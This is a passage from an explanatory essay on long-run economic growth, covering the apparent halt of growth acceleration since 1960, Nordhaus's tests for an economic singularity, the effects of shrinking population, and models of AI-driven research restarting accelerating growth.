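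The graph makes the trend look more regular than it was, and counting back from 2020 exaggerates the bend at the end, because a logarithmic axis stretches out the decades closest to that date. If the data run from 10,000 BCE to 2000, the years from 1960 to 2000 take up 17 percent of the axis, compared with 7 percent when counting back from 2100. A reader who redrew the graph with later end dates found that a straight line could pass through almost all the points, including the recent ones. The reader also noticed that Alexander had left out some dates, including several around the year 1, and all the periods in which output fell.

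The halt in acceleration is also visible without the graph. World output would double in about 14 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, but in about 19 years at that of the 2010s, when the economy was several times larger. Christiano also drew a version with the size of the economy on the horizontal axis instead of the date, and it shows the same change. The exact year of the halt is less certain because growth in the 1960s was unusually fast. Western Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States after the war, which would have raised world growth for a while even without underlying acceleration.

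Alexander attributed the halt to population leaving its hyperbolic path. Population growth had driven technological growth, but industrial societies turned their extra output into machines instead of people, and, as he put it, "tractors can't invent things". But slower population growth can't be the whole explanation. There are about 2.7 times as many people now as in 1960. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so technology should now be improving 2.7 times as fast, even though population growth has slowed. A halt follows only if ideas have also been getting harder to find (a positive β), as Alexander suspected.

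### Steady growth in the richest countries

World averages mix countries that are inventing new technology with countries that are adopting it, so the richest countries are a better place to look for an approaching acceleration. Growth there stopped speeding up earlier than it did in the world as a whole. American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, apart from wars and depressions. Sustaining that rate has taken the steep rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

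In 2002, Charles Jones estimated that about 80 percent of the growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 1993 came from longer schooling and a larger share of people doing research. Neither can keep rising indefinitely, because nobody can spend their whole life in school and the share of people doing research can't exceed 100 percent. China and India can supply many more researchers for some decades, but once education and research stop expanding, growth depends on the total population. Steady growth since 1880 may therefore be a temporary effect of changes that have limits, rather than the normal state of a modern economy.

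### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Recent data can help answer whether growth is about to accelerate again. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year, and looked for signs of it in American statistics. The paper was later published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus 2021).

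The cost of a standard computer calculation had fallen by about half every year since 1940. Nordhaus argued that this needn't matter much to the whole economy, because information can't replace food, and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily information can replace other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Buyers spend a growing share of their money on the good that is getting cheaper if the elasticity is above 1, and a shrinking share if it is below 1.

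Suppose an economy uses equal amounts of information and "stuff", and its output is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, multiplying information by 1,000 raises output to just under 2, and no amount of information could raise it past 2. If the elasticity is 1.25, the same increase raises output about 96-fold, and more information would raise it further.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and information capital (computers, software and similar goods) that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages are rising by 200 percent a year by year 80. Nordhaus tested for six early signs of acceleration that the simulation implies, plus a seventh based on consumers' spending.

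| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that are getting cheaper | From 1929 to 2012, it shifted slightly towards goods that were getting dearer | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| The share of income going to capital rises towards 100 percent | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000, to around 40 percent | Positive |
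| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | They got cheaper by 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s and 0.5 percent afterwards | Negative |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Information equipment and intellectual property rose from about 5 percent in 1960 to 10 percent in 2012 | Positive |
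| Wage growth speeds up | It rose slightly in the 1990s, then fell to 1.1 percent a year | Negative |

For the two positive results, Nordhaus extended the trend to estimate when capital would receive 80 percent of income, the level at which growth passed 20 percent in his simulation. The first put the date around 2100, plus or minus twenty years, and the second put it more than a century away. He also warned that part of the rise in capital's share might come from housing or errors in the statistics.

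Official statistics may miss much of what technology companies produce, but not nearly enough to suggest that growth is heading for 20 percent. Nordhaus argued that businesses buy 77 percent of information technology, so most of its benefits should show up in the output of other industries. Consumers buy the rest, which makes up about 2.5 percent of GDP. He supposed, as an upper limit, that the statistics understate productivity growth for these consumer goods by 10 percentage points a year, and concluded that they understate growth in the whole economy by only 0.025 points. But a tenth of 2.5 percent is 0.25 points, ten times his figure. That would be a substantial correction to productivity growth of 1.3 percent.

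Nordhaus's negative results are evidence against an acceleration already under way by 2014, but they are less informative about what might happen next. A new technology could change how easily machines replace workers, and his data would not show it. The mechanism he tested also differs from Kremer's. Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth in the simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. It accelerates because a rapidly improving kind of capital takes over from labour, not because more researchers have more ideas. The results are therefore little evidence about whether the older feedback could return.

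In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity and, judging only from economic trends, put the chance of one by 2100 at probably below 50 percent. The commenter thought Roodman's equation was too optimistic because it leaves out the tendency of slow periods to persist. After about forty years of relative stagnation, a forecaster should expect more of it, which might delay the equation's dates by at least 20 to 40 years. Nordhaus's method has the opposite weakness, because it relies on a few decades of data and a much more specific theory of how technology affects growth.

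### What a shrinking population would do

The demographic transition might eventually stop growth itself, as well as its acceleration. In many rich countries, women have about 1.5 children each, and if that became normal everywhere, world population would eventually fall by about 1 percent a year. Charles Jones showed in 2022 that in standard growth models, technology and incomes level off if the population keeps shrinking, an outcome he called the "Empty Planet".

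This is because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of further research. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, all its future work adds up to 100 years of work by the present population. The next table uses Kremer's general equation with λ at 1 and β at 3, and assumes that technology initially improves by 1 percent a year.

| Change in the number of researchers | Technology after 100 years, compared with the start | Growth of technology by then, percent a year | Most that technology can ever improve |
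|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3 percent a year | 2.72 times | 1.0 | no limit |
| Stays the same | 1.59 times | 0.25 | no limit |
| Falls by 0.5 percent a year | 1.50 times | 0.18 | 1.91 times |
| Falls by 1 percent a year | 1.43 times | 0.13 | 1.59 times |

Whether the population is stable or falling makes little difference in the first century, because most of the slowdown comes from losing the growth in researchers. In the longer run, a stable population can improve its technology without limit, though ever more slowly, while a shrinking one eventually reaches a limit. Even if ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), technology could improve only 2.72-fold while the population fell by 1 percent a year.

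Jones also found that a society that waits too long may remain on the shrinking path even if it later adopts the birth rate that would be best for everyone. But people matter in his model only as a source of ideas, so another source of ideas could also offer an escape.

In 2026 Hanson argued that the industrial era will probably end in decline rather than a plateau, because modern cultures are drifting away from habits that would let them survive. Farming villages changed slowly, and competition between them tended to eliminate harmful customs. Industrial societies let businesses compete to improve products, but they mostly shield government, charity and family life from competition. They have also become more alike, which leaves fewer alternatives to select from. Hanson sees low fertility as the clearest sign of this drift. He expects innovation to fall even faster than population, and high-fertility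 groups such as the Amish to eventually replace the societies that invented modern technology.

There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number has doubled roughly every twenty years for more than a century. At that rate, they would need almost 300 years to reach 8 billion. Such a long forecast assumes that their descendants will keep having large families and refusing most modern technology, even when they make up a large share of the world's population. Fertility is low and has fallen in societies with very different cultures and governments, but Hanson's explanation for low fertility is speculative.

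Hanson does not regard the decline as permanent, because industry could rise again from a population that had returned to something like farming life. A reader objected that the easily mined coal would be gone by then, but also noted that the survivors would inherit books, improved crops and much useful knowledge. Hanson thinks machines able to do nearly all human jobs could prevent the decline if people allowed them to develop freely, but he expects governments to restrict them.

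### Machines as new researchers

Karnofsky and Davidson think machines that can do research as well as people could restart the acceleration. For most of history, extra output supported more people, some of whom had ideas. With such machines, extra output could be used to build more machines, which would also produce ideas, so growth would no longer depend on the birth rate. Alexander ends his argument about 1960 with the same point.

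*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a common model in which AI improves its own efficiency, A, while the number of computer chips stays fixed. The amount of AI labour is then proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is 1, growth accelerates only if β is below 1. This condition is stricter than the one for Kremer's loop, which needed a β below 3 when land's share was one-third. In Kremer's loop, a 10 percent improvement in technology supported 33 percent more people, whereas a 10 percent improvement in software gives only 10 percent more AI labour.

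If output can also buy more chips, power stations and robots, the condition becomes easier to meet. If machines replace workers in Kremer's equations and a fixed share of output goes to building them, growth explodes under the same condition as before, when β is below λ divided by the share of output that goes to inputs nobody can make more of, such as land. The published version of Bloom and colleagues' study gives a β of 3.1 for the whole American economy (the working paper had 3.4). At 3.1, growth would explode if that share were a tenth but not if it were a third. This assumes that machines can do every job, including all research, which is far more than current systems can do.

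Nordhaus's argument about substitution matters most if machines can do only some jobs. If research also needs slow experiments, scarce materials or human judgement, unlimited machine thinking would raise output only until those ran short. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, output never doubles. Karnofsky replies that growth could start to speed up before everything was automated, if automation went faster than it has in the past. Growth would then depend on how quickly people could automate whatever still limited it.

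### Faster than exponential, but without a singularity

Another objection is that the usual equations assume each improvement immediately speeds up the next, whereas designing and training a new AI system takes months and building a new kind of chip factory takes years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

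Suppose a quantity starts at 2 and increases by its own square in every round. In continuous time, this rule produces a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a definite date. If each round takes a year, the quantity goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10 trillion in five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the quantity remains finite in every year. By contrast, a quantity that increases by 1 in each round becomes infinite after two years if the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must keep shortening quickly enough to fit.

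The paper considers it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero, since some steps will always take a minimum amount of time. It therefore expects faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity to be the normal case, whereas the equations economists usually use rule it out. In the sequence it finds plausible, AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then speeds up as machines take over and generation times shorten, settles into a much faster exponential once these reach their minimum, and finally levels off.

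Change could be worryingly fast even without a singularity. If machines made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, each year would bring what is now a decade of progress.

The paper also makes it harder to interpret any accelerating curve. A quantity that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after will never become infinite if that pattern continues, though it might seem to be heading there. Whether a process has a singularity depends on how it would behave at sizes nobody has observed, so data from a limited period can't settle the question, even if that period is ten thousand years of economic history.

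### How much depends on the history before 1800

The case for renewed acceleration depends less on the early record than its frequent use of long-run graphs suggests. Whether machines could restart the feedback depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which inputs are scarce and how well machines can replace people, all of which researchers can study today. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says that most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods. That result comes from theory, so it would hold even if the long-run acceleration turned out not to have happened.

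Early history matters because it is the only long test of the feedback between population and ideas. World population grew about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500. If its growth rate stayed the same throughout, the extra people either only just made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas or had little to do with progress. An economy of machines would then need some advantage over an economy of farmers, such as depending less on land, for its growth to accelerate. If population growth did accelerate, the feedback was strong enough at least once, which makes it easier to believe that it could be again. The population figures are too poor to show which happened.

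Forecasts of a date depend much more heavily on the long record. Roodman's curve puts the explosion in the 2040s only because it extends the relationship between size and growth from earlier millennia. Its median date for 30 percent growth is 2043. Davidson calculated that this date moves to about 2075 if the curve starts from 3.5 percent growth in 2020 instead of 7 percent, and to 2110 or later if it starts from 2 percent, the recent rate in the richest countries. He also thinks none of these dates can show when advanced AI will arrive. The curve describes growth when more output leads to more minds, so using it to predict when machines will restore that link assumes the link already exists.
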